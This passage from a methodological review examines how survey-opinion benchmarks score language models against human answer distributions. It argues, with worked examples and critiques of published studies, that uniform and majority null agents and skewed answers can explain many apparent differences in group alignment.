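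AC1 and PABAK are reasonable additions when a researcher wants to measure how consistently people labelled the data and there is no doubt that they read it. They shouldn't be the only evidence that a model understands anything. If a sample of 200 items contains four violations, changing the statistic won't help much, and the researcher needs to find and label more violations.

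## Closeness to a distribution of answers

How close a null agent comes to a distribution of human answers depends on how skewed the answers are and on which distance the researcher uses. Total variation distance (TVD) is the simplest case. If s is the modal share, the majority null's distance from the target is 1 − s. The uniform null's distance is the total amount by which the more popular options exceed an equal share:

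TVD(p, uniform) = Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K), summed over the options with pₖ > 1/K

With two options, the uniform null's TVD from the target is s − 0.5, where s is the share of people who give the more common answer, and the majority null's is 1 − s. The two are equal when s is 75 percent. The uniform null is closer when fewer people agree, and the majority null is closer when more do. If 60 percent of people say yes, the uniform null is 0.10 from the target and the majority null is 0.40 from it. If 90 percent say yes, the uniform null is 0.40 away and the majority null 0.10. One of the two nulls is always within 0.25 of the target, so a TVD of 0.25 on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence that a model understands the questions.

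With more options, the point where the two nulls are equally close also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. On a four-option question, the uniform null is always closer when the modal share is below 50 percent, and the majority null is always closer when it is above 62.5 percent. Between those points, either can be closer. For example, if the modal share is 55 percent, the majority null's distance is 0.45. The uniform null's distance is 0.30 if the other 45 percent spread evenly over the three remaining options, but 0.50 if they all choose the same one.

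The table gives each agent's result on the two-question example, with question A (40, 30, 20 and 10 percent) first and question B (85, 10, 4 and 1 percent) second. Higher is better for the Wasserstein score, and lower is better in the other columns. The Jensen–Shannon and KL divergences use base-2 logarithms.

| Agent | TVD (A, B) | Wasserstein score (A, B) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (A, B) | KL divergence (A, B) |
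|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| Uniform null | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.57 | 0.04, 0.31 | 0.15, 1.22 |
| Average-human null | 0.225, 0.225 | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.19 |
| Majority null (always first) | 0.60, 0.15 | 0.67, 0.93 | 0.40, 0.08 | infinite |
| Median option on each question | 0.70, 0.15 | 0.73, 0.93 | 0.49, 0.08 | infinite |

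On TVD, the example model averages 0.15, far better than the uniform null (0.40) or the majority null (0.375). But it is only slightly better than the uniform null on question A, and it only matches the majority null on question B. An agent that gave equal shares on A and the most popular answer on B would average 0.175, and building it would require knowing only which question is contested and which answer is most popular on the other. Researchers should therefore compare a model with both nulls on each question as well as on average.

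### Wasserstein scores

The uniform null has a Wasserstein alignment score of 0.83 on question A. In the study by Santurkar and colleagues, ada got the same score for low-income Americans, though on different questions.

Raw scores bunch near the top because the formula divides by the largest possible distance, which occurs only when everyone chooses one end of the scale and the model puts all its probability on the other. An agent that spreads its probability never reaches that distance. The uniform null scores lowest when everyone chooses the same end, and even then its probability has to move only half the length of the scale on average, so its score never falls below 0.5, however many options there are. On a five-point scale, an agent that always picks the middle option also scores at least 0.5 on every question, because no answer is more than half the scale away. On the two-question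 example, the uniform null averages 0.70, the majority null 0.80, the average-human null 0.87 and the example model 0.91, so the example model scores only 0.21 above the uniform null.

The majority null isn't the best single-option guess under this score. If an agent always gives option k, the earth mover's distance is the average number of steps between k and people's answers:

WD = Σᵢ pᵢ |i − k|

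so the score equals the partial credit that Toubia and colleagues would give the same guess on average. The option with the smallest average distance is the median, the answer in the middle when people are lined up from one end of the scale to the other. On question A the first option is the most popular, but only 40 percent chose it and the median is the second. Always answering with the second option scores 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the first. On question B the median and the most popular option are the same.

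The best single guess can be an option that hardly anyone chose. If 45 percent of people pick each end of a four-point scale and 5 percent pick each middle option, an agent that always gives a middle option scores 0.53, one that always gives an end scores 0.50, and the uniform null scores 0.87. A researcher who wants the strongest single-option null under this metric should therefore use the median, and report the majority null only if readers need to compare results with other studies.

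On question B, always choosing the first option scores 0.930, and the example model scores 0.927. The model's share for every option is slightly wrong, and a few of these errors are far from the popular end. The null model's only error is leaving out the 15 percent of people who chose other options, mostly the neighbouring one. A benchmark made up of lopsided questions like B could therefore rank a reasonable model below an agent that gives the same answer to everything.

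### Jensen–Shannon, KL and chi-square

Jensen–Shannon divergence makes most distances look small. When two distributions are similar, it is approximately

JS(p, q) ≈ 0.18 Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² / mₖ

where m is their midpoint. Because the differences are squared, halving every difference cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The uniform null is 0.20 from question A by TVD but only 0.04 by Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a paper that reports one minus the divergence would call this null 96 percent aligned. By Jensen–Shannon distance the figure is 0.20 again.

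For an agent that puts everything on the most popular option, the divergence depends only on the modal share, as TVD does:

JS = 1 + ½ [s log₂ s − (1 + s) log₂(1 + s)]

With two options, the majority null overtakes the uniform null at about 83 percent agreement under Jensen–Shannon divergence, compared with 75 percent under TVD, so single-option agents do somewhat worse under Jensen–Shannon. The difference is clearer on question B, where the majority null matches the example model on TVD and the Wasserstein score but has more than three times the model's Jensen–Shannon divergence.

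KL divergence goes further. The uniform null's divergence from the target has a simple form:

KL(p‖uniform) = log K − H(p)

which is the amount by which the entropy of the human answers falls short of its maximum. The majority null's divergence is infinite unless everyone gave the same answer, so under KL the uniform null beats it even on a question where 99 percent of people agree.

KL divergence is also infinite when a model rounds its stated percentage for a rare answer to zero. Meister and colleagues give an example in which people's answers split 60, 35 and 5 percent and the prediction is 60, 40 and 0 percent. The TVD is 0.05, but the KL divergence is infinite. They chose TVD for their benchmark partly for this reason.

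Researchers sometimes avoid an infinite divergence by giving every option a small minimum probability, but the null's score then depends on the minimum they choose. On question A, the majority null's divergence is 2.2 bits if each unpopular option gets 1 percent and 4.1 bits if each gets 0.1 percent. Reversing the order of the distributions also gives a finite result, log₂(1/s), which is 1.3 bits on question A and 0.2 on question B. A paper that reports KL for a single-option null has to state both the order and the minimum, or readers can't interpret the figure.

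With p as the human distribution and q as the model's, the chi-square divergence is

χ²(q‖p) = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)² / pₖ

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* measures closeness with both χ² and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. The study had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, answer as a group of security analysts, and compared their percentages with those from a published survey of 20 practitioners. Each model gave nearly the same distribution in all ten runs, so chance variation between runs can't explain the mismatch with people. Most models scored close to the practitioners on 1 − JS but far from them on 1/(1 + χ²), and the models' ranking differed markedly between the two scores. The paper concludes that the models reproduced the overall shape of human opinion but gave too much probability to rare options.

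A uniform null would show much the same pattern of high Jensen–Shannon scores and low chi-square scores. On question B it scores 0.69 by 1 − JS and 0.12 by 1/(1 + χ²), and most of its chi-square divergence comes from the option that 1 percent of people chose. The pattern is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the shape of human opinion. The paper computed a chance baseline by shuffling answers, but only for its tests on individual respondents, not for the distributions.

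The gap also comes partly from how the two scores are built. For small mismatches of any kind, χ² is about 5.5 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence in base 2, so a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.05 becomes a score of 0.95 on one scale and about 0.78 on the other, even when no option is rare. Conveniently, the majority null's chi-square score equals the modal share, which is 0.40 on question A and 0.85 on question B. On question B this is slightly higher than the example model's 0.84. But with only 20 respondents, there may be options that nobody chose, and a model that gives any probability to such an option has an infinite chi-square divergence.

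### Two benchmarks from 2024

*WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores of both nulls for each question, so the effect of skew is easy to see in real data. It uses 36 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, and samples up to five respondents from each combination of continent, education level and urban or rural home. Four models predicted each person's answer from their country, education and type of settlement. Predictions were scored by Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so one minus the distance is comparable to the alignment score.

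On the importance of family, where nearly everyone gives the top answer, the majority null's distance was 0.02 and the uniform null's was 0.48. On whether incomes should be more equal, where people's answers spread over the whole scale, the majority null's distance was 0.42 and the uniform null's was 0.09. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best model, matched the majority null on the family question with a distance of 0.02, but its distance of 0.23 on the income question was much worse than the uniform null's.

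Averaged over all 36 questions, the distance was 0.17 for the uniform null and 0.26 for the majority null. It was 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.16 for Mixtral, but 0.30 and 0.38 for two smaller models, Vicuna and Alpaca. In the published distances for each question, GPT-3.5 Turbo was closer than the uniform null on 18 questions, tied with it on two and farther on 16.

The main result of Zhao and colleagues was the share of questions on which a model came within 0.2 of the human distribution. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 75 percent of questions, and the uniform null did so on 64 percent. At the stricter threshold of 0.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on 12 questions and the uniform null on 11 or 12, depending on rounding. Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent success therefore required no knowledge of the questions or the respondents.

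In November 2024, Meister and colleagues released a benchmark that tested more ways of getting a distribution out of a model. It drew on three datasets:

- 100 contentious OpinionQA questions, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people in the United States.
- 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international surveys, chosen because countries disagreed strongly about them.
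- A new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books on a New York Times list, with separate results for Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. Some prompts only named the group whose answers the model should predict. Others also gave that group's real answer percentages on five similar questions, information that no uniform null uses.

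The researchers obtained each distribution by reading the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer letters as its next token (a word or piece of a word), asking the model to write a string of 30 letters as if 30 people had answered, or asking it to state the percentages. Stated percentages worked best. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest average total variation distance (TVD), 0.226, followed by GPT-4 at 0.229. The strings of letters gave TVDs between 0.278 and 0.328. The uniform null had a TVD of 0.363 and the majority null had one of 0.712.

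All three models whose token probabilities were available did worse than the uniform null when the researchers used those probabilities as their answers. GPT-3.5 had a distance of 0.455, Llama 3 had 0.495 and GPT-4 had 0.550. GPT-4's token probabilities were concentrated on one or two answers. It was second best when it stated percentages, so its result here isn't evidence that it had less information about public opinion than an agent giving equal shares. Meister and colleagues found the same problem in a simpler test, where the prompt gave the chance of heads for a biased coin. The models' token probabilities were far from that chance, although their stated percentages and strings of flips were close to it.

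Adjusting the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities, brought GPT-4 down to 0.273 and GPT-3.5 to 0.296 but left Llama 3 at 0.469. A high enough temperature makes any distribution nearly uniform, so a full search for the best temperature should never leave a model much worse than the uniform null. Llama 3's result suggests the search stopped too early.

The average over the three datasets hides large differences in how hard the uniform null is to beat:

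| Dataset | Uniform null | Majority null, as reported | Best result when the prompt only names the group | Best result with five example questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.381 | 0.731 | 0.181 (GPT-4) | 0.146 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.486 | 0.692 | 0.275 (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.208 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Books | 0.223 | 0.700 | 0.226 (GPT-3.5) | 0.207 (Claude 3 Opus) |

On the political and international questions, the best distances with five example questions were less than half the uniform null's. On the book ratings, no model beat the uniform null when the prompt only named the group, and adding the real answers to five similar questions helped only a little. Meister and colleagues conclude that models are harder to steer on matters of taste than on politics. That may be true, but a reader who compared only the raw distances could miss it, because 0.226 on books looks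 better than 0.275 on international surveys.

The distances reported for the uniform and majority nulls on the book ratings can't both be right. Every one of those questions has four options. At most three options can exceed an equal share, and none can exceed the modal share s, so the uniform null's distance is at most 3(s − 0.25). A uniform distance of 0.223 then requires an average modal share of at least 0.324, which limits the majority null's distance to 0.676, but the reported value is 0.700. OpinionQA has the same problem if its questions have at most five options, as Jo reports. The majority null's distance there can be at most about 0.675, but the reported value is 0.731. The overall figures of 0.363 and 0.712 are also incompatible unless many questions have six or more options.

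The majority figure is probably the wrong one. Democrats answered "very unlikely" to 33 percent of the book questions, so their most popular answer must have had an average share of at least 33 percent. The majority null's distance is therefore at most 0.67. The error doesn't affect the models' scores or their comparison with the uniform null, which is the stronger of the two nulls on this benchmark.

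### Opinion simulation in 2026

Newer studies test stronger models, but few report a null agent. *SimBench* includes one in its score, and Grief-Albert and colleagues report the uniform null beside every result. They used 59 four-option questions from a Pew survey on economic inequality, with targets for the American public and six groups, such as Democrats and people with high incomes. The uniform null had an average TVD of 0.271, compared with 0.142 for Claude Opus 4.6, which stated percentages.

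The other six models came in three pairs, each with a base model (trained only on raw text) and a version trained further as an assistant. When the assistant models stated percentages, the two larger ones beat the uniform null, with distances of 0.185 and 0.213, but the smallest did not, with 0.285. In the emulation test, the models gave 100 free-text answers per question, and an LLM judge matched each answer to an option. The assistant models had distances between 0.372 and 0.458 in this test, much worse than the uniform null. Their repeated answers were too similar to reproduce the spread of human opinion.

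Whether the base models beat the uniform null depended on the metric. They did so in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21, about half, on TVD. Grief-Albert and colleagues explain that the base models often put probability on an option next to the right one, which Wasserstein distance penalizes only lightly but TVD penalizes as much as any other mistake. The uniform null always puts a quarter of its probability on the far end of the scale, so its penalty is larger when the metric counts distance along the scale.

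Skew affected these comparisons too. On TVD, all three base models beat the uniform null for Democrats and for very liberal people, and none did for Republicans or very conservative people. The models' distances differed only modestly between these groups, but the uniform null's distance fell from 0.325 for Democrats and 0.343 for very liberal people to 0.250 for Republicans and 0.235 for very conservative people.

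Grief-Albert and colleagues don't report a majority null, but their figure for the uniform null puts a lower bound on its distance. The uniform null's distance is always at least s − 1/K, so the average modal share was at most 0.521. The majority null's distance would therefore have been at least 0.479, worse than any model's average in the study. Their Wasserstein distances are measured in steps along the scale. Dividing them by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives alignment scores of 0.81 for the uniform null, 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.77 for the worst of the assistant models in the emulation test. Every model's average over the seven populations falls between 0.77 and 0.91.

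Jo reports no null agent. The study fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the answer distributions of 70 percent of the OpinionQA questions. This lowered the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions that the model hadn't seen in training. Adjusting the original model's temperature, with one setting for all questions, lowered it to 0.17. A very high temperature gives every answer a nearly equal share, so the best setting should be about as good as the uniform null or better. The uniform null's distance was therefore probably at least 0.17, so the fine-tuned model probably beat it.

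The average-human null would be a more useful test of what the fine-tuned model learned. Jo concludes that the model generalized to unseen questions, and found that training on almost any topic improved results on almost every other. But a model could get some of that improvement by learning what Pew answers usually look like, for instance that few people pick the last option. An average distribution computed from the training questions would capture this without using the text of the new question. Jo found that the gains were largest between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. This is some evidence that the model learned more than the typical distribution of answers, but we would need the null's score to tell how much more.

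Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, also leave out null agents. They asked three models to rate how important God is in a person's life, from 1 to 10, answering as members of 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States. Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, did worst on the Chinese groups, with a normalized Wasserstein distance of 0.436. The other two models, Gemma3-12B and Bielik-11B, did best on those groups, with distances of 0.199 and 0.173. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute these two results to the shape of the Chinese distribution, since 52 percent of Chinese respondents answered 1 and a narrow peak is easier to approximate than a broad distribution.

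That holds only for an agent that puts its probability near the peak. The uniform null is farther from the peaked Chinese answers than from the American ones. The earth mover's distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two averages, which are 2.8 for Chinese respondents and 5.5 for the uniform null. After division by 9, the uniform null's distance from the pooled Chinese answers is therefore at least 0.30, and because 52 percent of respondents answered 1, it is at most about 0.31. For the pooled American answers, which average 6.7 with 39 percent at 10, the distance is between 0.13 and 0.22.

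Qwen did worse on the Chinese groups than the uniform null, an agent that gives every number equal probability, would do on the pooled Chinese answers. On the American groups, all three models had average distances between 0.288 and 0.348, above the uniform null's upper limit of 0.22. These comparisons are rough because the models' distances are averages over separate groups, and the uniform null's average over those groups would be somewhat higher than its distance from the pooled answers.

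The paper describes Gemma as answering about 7 for nearly every group, but reports a distance of 0.199 between its answers and the Chinese answers. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a constant null that always answers 7 would be at least 0.47 from the Chinese answers.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik on other survey answers from the five American groups it had matched worst. Its average distance for those groups fell from 0.34 to 0.28, with a consistent improvement across all five, which they count as a success. But 0.28 is still above the uniform null's limit for Americans as a whole, so the fine-tuned model may have remained worse than an agent that answers without reading the question.

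## Comparing how well a model matches different groups

Researchers often compare a model's scores for different groups of people. Even a null agent, which has learned nothing from anyone, scores higher for some groups than for others. So if a model scores 0.90 for group X and 0.84 for group Y, the gap may not come from anything the model learned. Researchers say that such a model represents X better, and they may attribute the gap to the text it learned from or the people who rated its answers.

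Suppose two groups answer the same four-option question. Group X's answers split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, as in question A of the running example, and group Y's split 85, 10, 4 and 1 percent, as in question B. A model whose prompt names no group predicts 55, 25, 15 and 5 percent. The table gives Wasserstein alignment scores.

| Agent | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform null | 0.83 | 0.57 |
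| Constant null (always the first option) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Model | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Model minus uniform null | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Model minus constant null | 0.23 | −0.09 |

The uniform null matches X much better than Y only because X's answers are more evenly spread. The order reverses for the constant null. A model that spreads its probability widely therefore tends to look close to groups whose members disagree, while one that concentrates on popular answers tends to look close to groups whose members agree.

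The raw scores are still correct that the model is farther from Y, and anyone who uses it to predict Y's answers should expect larger errors. But the gap doesn't show that the model has learned X's views rather than Y's.

### The entropy explanation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argued that this effect explains much of what earlier studies found about groups. In a 2024 revision, they gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, which covers matters such as sex, employment, health insurance and income. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they took each model's answer from its next-token probabilities for the answer letters.

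The entropy of people's answers varied greatly between questions. For example, answers to the question about sex were split almost evenly, but most people answered "no" when asked whether the person had given birth in the past year. Each model's answers had similar entropy on every question, and larger models tended to have higher entropy.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to the letters. They shuffled the answers, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and measured

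A-bias = P(model chooses "A") − 1/K

averaged over the possible orders of the K answers. A model that paid no attention to letters or positions would score 0. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and those with up to a few billion parameters often put nearly everything on "A". Training as an assistant didn't remove it.

In a further test on open models, shuffling the letters and the positions separately showed that the letters usually had the stronger effect. When the label "B" was replaced with "I", small models favoured "I", perhaps because it often begins an English sentence. Such biases can easily produce a false finding about groups. For example, reversing the two answers to the question about sex would make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too many men.

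To remove the bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all orders of the options, or over a sample of orders when there were too many. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size. This is partly arithmetic, because if a model always picks "A", averaging over all orders gives each answer an equal share. The adjustment therefore turns a constant null into a uniform null. The result shows that the content of the options had little effect on the base models' answers, but it doesn't show that the models had estimated an even split.

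The adjusted answers of models trained as assistants varied more between questions, but they were usually still more evenly spread than people's. On average, every model was closer to the uniform distribution than to the US population or any of the 50 states. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's, but they were nearer to the census than to the uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

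That count doesn't mean that the uniform null would have beaten GPT-4 on the other 19. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the model's distance from people with its distance from uniform, whereas a test against the null compares the model's distance from people with the null's distance from people. Suppose 90 percent of people say no and a model predicts 65 percent. By their measure, KL(model‖people), the model is 0.07 bits from uniform and 0.33 bits from people, so it counts as closer to uniform. But the uniform null is 0.74 bits from people, so the model predicts their answers much better than the null does.

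Their result about groups doesn't depend on this count. They plotted each model's alignment with each state against the entropy of that state's answers, and found that alignment rose roughly linearly with entropy. A model that gave near-uniform answers would produce this pattern without any information about the states. In the example, the uniform null is 0.18 bits from group X and 1.71 bits from group Y by the same measure.

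The pattern recurred on opinion surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 1,500 questions and 60 US groups from the data of Santurkar and colleagues, and about 2,300 questions and 60 countries from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They kept each study's alignment metric. On the US questions, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 assistant models, which had used the most computing power in pretraining, departed from the pattern at first. After the researchers averaged over the orders of the answer options, Llama 2 70B Chat followed the same trend as the others.

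### Earlier claims about groups

Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Roman Catholic Americans, and that models reflected people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the most aligned groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories of income, ideology and religion. They also found that people over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers in theirs. A null model that picks answers uniformly at random would therefore produce the same pattern, so the scores are not good evidence that base models had picked up the opinions of poorer or more moderate people.

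The explanation works less well for models trained on human feedback. Santurkar and colleagues found that such training made models match liberal, educated and wealthy people more closely. The base model ada scored 0.822 for moderates, 0.811 for very conservative people and 0.791 for very liberal people. Text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback, scored 0.705, 0.661 and 0.711 for the same groups. The uniform null gives only one ranking of these groups, so it can't account for the different rankings of both models.

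Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberals could still come from biases towards particular answer letters and positions. They didn't test this on the models in question, because they left OpenAI's models out of the opinion surveys to save money. The shift could also be partly due to how concentrated the models' answers are. Text-davinci-003 put almost all its probability on one answer to some questions, such as more than 99 percent on approving of Joe Biden. Such a model scores best with groups whose members agree with each other, provided it picks the answer they favour, so the shift probably reflects some real agreement with liberals. By the same reasoning, if such a model scores badly for a group that largely agrees, such as the over-65s, it has probably chosen different answers from theirs.

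The finding that models were far from the US public as a whole also survives, since it doesn't depend on a ranking of groups.

The study's main limits are that its models date from 2019 to 2024 and that it relied on next-token probabilities. Eight alternative prompts for single questions gave similar results on the open models, but all of them also used the probabilities of answer letters. Meister and colleagues found that percentages stated by a model can come much closer to people's answers. *QSTN* (2025) reports similar results on four election and opinion surveys from the United States and Germany. Compared with having models choose an option, asking for percentages reduced the total variation distance from people's answers by 0.06 to 0.17 on three of the surveys, while using next-token probabilities increased it by 0.15 and 0.19 on the two German ones.

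### Newer models and other ways of answering

For models that concentrate on one answer, recent work has found the reverse of the 2023 pattern. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer survey questions as members of various groups, then used a statistical test to compare its answers with each group's. The higher the entropy of the human answers to a question, the more groups the model failed to match. This compares questions rather than groups, but it is what one would expect of an agent that nearly always gives the same answer.

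In an extreme case from *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a version of Tulu 3 70B fine-tuned on World Values Survey data predicted how individuals in 12 countries answered whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. It predicted 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents. The mean human answer on the ten-point scale was 2.23 in Nigeria, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 3.44 in Kenya. With partial credit for near misses, always answering 1 scores 0.86, 0.85 and 0.73 in these countries. The model would therefore seem to match Nigerians better than Kenyans, although it gave the same answer for everyone.

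*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is the fullest check on 2026 models. The study put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and used each model's most common answer over 20 attempts. It compared these answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, giving partial credit for near misses. The models were closer to richer and more educated people, and closer to Protestants than to Muslims by 0.051. The largest gap between countries, 0.090, was for Sweden and Bulgaria.

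With this metric, a null agent's score for a group depends more on how close people's answers are to the middle of the scale than on their entropy. Random agents and agents that pick the middle both score best with people who answer near the middle, so they score badly for a group split between the two ends, even though its entropy is fairly high. Wightman and colleagues therefore calculated scores for a null agent that always gives the exact midpoint. Its scores varied between social groups, but in a different pattern from the models' scores, and they conclude that moderate or extreme answering styles can't explain their main findings. For countries, they plotted each model's scores against how far people's answers were from the midpoint, which is nearly the same information as the null agent's score.

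This is good evidence that some of the differences between groups are real in newer models, but it is weaker for models that often answer near the middle. Wightman and colleagues name Mistral Large as one of these models. They also name Claude Opus 4.7 in the main text, but Claude Opus 4.6 in the appendix. Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708, compared with 0.581 for GPT-5.5. Wightman and colleagues report the midpoint null's results only as deviations from its own average, so a reader can't tell how much of the two models' lead comes from choosing middle options.

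Reward models, which score replies during the training of language models, may still show the older pattern. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted the rewards that seven of these models gave to survey answers into distributions and compared them with those of 60 groups in OpinionQA. People with incomes under $30,000 were again among the groups matched best. The rankings of groups were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 overall and 0.91 within the income categories.

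Even randomly generated distributions tend to be closer to a group with evenly spread answers than to one where nearly everybody agrees. Average ranks would therefore differ between groups even if the reward models had independent preferences, whereas Elle argues that they would be about the same. A reward model that gives similar rewards to every option has a nearly uniform distribution, so it also tends to be closer to the group with evenly spread answers. The agreement between models could therefore come mostly from the human data, and the uniform null's score for each group would show whether it does.

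Calibration can also move a model's answers towards the uniform null. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used real survey answers to fit a regression that adjusts each percentage a model gives. This raised alignment by 16.3 percent on average, but lowered it for some groups. On the World Values Survey, 9 of the 15 calibrated results from prompts that named no group were exactly 80.3 percent, although they came from four different models and three ways of answering. Most likely, the regression gave every option the same value regardless of the model's percentages, which becomes a uniform distribution after rescaling to 100 percent. If so, calibration would tend to help groups with evenly spread answers most, regardless of how accurate the model's original percentages were for them.

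### Scoring the null agents for each group

A researcher who wants to compare groups can use the following procedure.

1. Calculate the score of each null agent for every group, using the same questions, survey weights and metric as for the model. The uniform null is essential for distributions. For single answers, use a random agent and one that always picks the middle. If the model's answers are concentrated on a few options, add a constant null that gives the same option to every question.
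2. Compare the model's ranking of the groups with each null's ranking, for example with a rank correlation. If the model's ranking closely follows a null's, it is little evidence about whose views the model has learned.
3. Subtract the null's score from the model's for each group, and publish all three numbers.

The differences between the model's scores and the null's are also hard to compare across groups, because a null leaves more room for improvement in some groups than in others. In the example, the model beats the uniform null by 0.27 for group Y and by 0.07 for group X, but no agent could beat that null by more than 0.17 for X. If a model scored the same for every group, subtracting the null's scores would rank the groups in the reverse of the null's order. A difference above zero shows that the model did better than that null for the group, but a larger difference for Y than for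 X doesn't show that the model represents Y better.

The ranking can also depend on chance. Nguyen (2026) tested a dozen models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* and found that their apparent position among the world's cultures often could not be distinguished from variation due to random sampling and rewording the prompts. Researchers should repeat the comparison with reworded prompts before explaining why one group comes out ahead.

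Another, group-blind baseline helps test whether a model reflects anything specific to a group. It predicts the average distribution of all groups on each question. A model that beats this baseline for a group must differ from the average in a way that brings it closer to that group.

Comparing two prompts for the same group avoids much of the problem, because the null model's score stays fixed. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) replaced the whole demographic identity in prompts to Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The predictions moved by less than 2 percent of their error, and not consistently towards the new group's real answers. When a model's predictions barely change with the group, any difference between its scores for two groups comes almost entirely from the groups' answers.

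Robbani also trained a simple predictor on the activity of one small part of the model. Its predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey data than the model's own answers, but they hardly reflected how the groups ranked on any particular question. A system can therefore match each group more closely on average without capturing how the groups differ. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by checking whether questions that divide groups of people in similar ways also do so in a model's answers. The uniform null fails this test because it predicts no differences between groups. Neither of the two steering methods tested reproduced the human pattern well.

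### Country scores for DeepSeek-R1

The procedure is well suited to the results of Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to state percentages for 144 World Values Survey questions, and used the Wasserstein alignment score to compare the results with the answers of 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Liu et al. suggest that the large amount of English and Spanish text online may explain the gap.

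The first step would be to calculate the uniform null's score for each country, which needs only the published survey percentages. If people in Egypt and Myanmar agree with each other more than Americans and Chileans do, the null will also score lower for Egypt and Myanmar. DeepSeek-R1's scores also varied more from question to question in the low-scoring countries, which would happen if its predictions were too evenly spread on questions where nearly everyone there agrees. This is only a hint, since real disagreement with the model could have the same effect.

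The scores for Egypt and Myanmar may be no better than the null's. The uniform null scored 0.83 on the 36 World Values Survey questions in *WORLDVALUESBENCH*, and probably 0.80 on the questions Kambhatla and colleagues used for testing. Both figures come from other questions and populations, so checking this would require the null's scores for both countries on these 144 questions.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the options mattered by shuffling them. The country scores before and after shuffling had correlations between 0.966 and 0.997, depending on the model, while the uniform null would have a correlation of exactly 1. A high correlation shows that the ranking of countries is stable, which could be due to either the models' knowledge or the skew of each country's answers. It doesn't prove that the models had no bias towards particular positions.

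DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same for the United States as a group-blind baseline, the average distribution across countries. The model did better than the baseline for some developed countries and worse for most others. It did worse even for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, which had some of the highest raw scores, so those scores are not evidence that the model had learned much about these countries in particular.

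The developed countries where DeepSeek-R1 beat the average are better evidence that it leans towards particular populations. One other possible explanation is that people in those countries give more evenly spread answers than the world average, so a uniform null would also beat the average there. If the null's scores ruled this out, the finding that DeepSeek-R1 is closer to some rich countries would stand, although the list of countries would differ from the one based on raw scores.

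## Rescaling scores so that zero means no better than a null agent

A researcher who knows a null agent's score can build it into the metric, so that readers don't have to compare two numbers. The general formula is

rescaled score = (score − null score) / (perfect score − null score)

A perfect match gets 1, the null agent gets 0, and a model that does worse than the null agent gets a negative score. Researchers often multiply the result by 100. For a distance, a perfect match is 0 and the formula becomes

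rescaled score = 1 − model's distance / null agent's distance

which is the share of the null agent's error that the model avoids. In the two-question example, the model's average Wasserstein score is 0.913 and the uniform null's is 0.702, so the model's rescaled score is 0.71.

Several familiar statistics have this form. Cohen's kappa is accuracy rescaled so that chance agreement becomes 0. Youden's J is balanced accuracy rescaled so that a judge who always gives the same verdict scores 0. R² compares a regression's squared error with that of an agent that always predicts the average.

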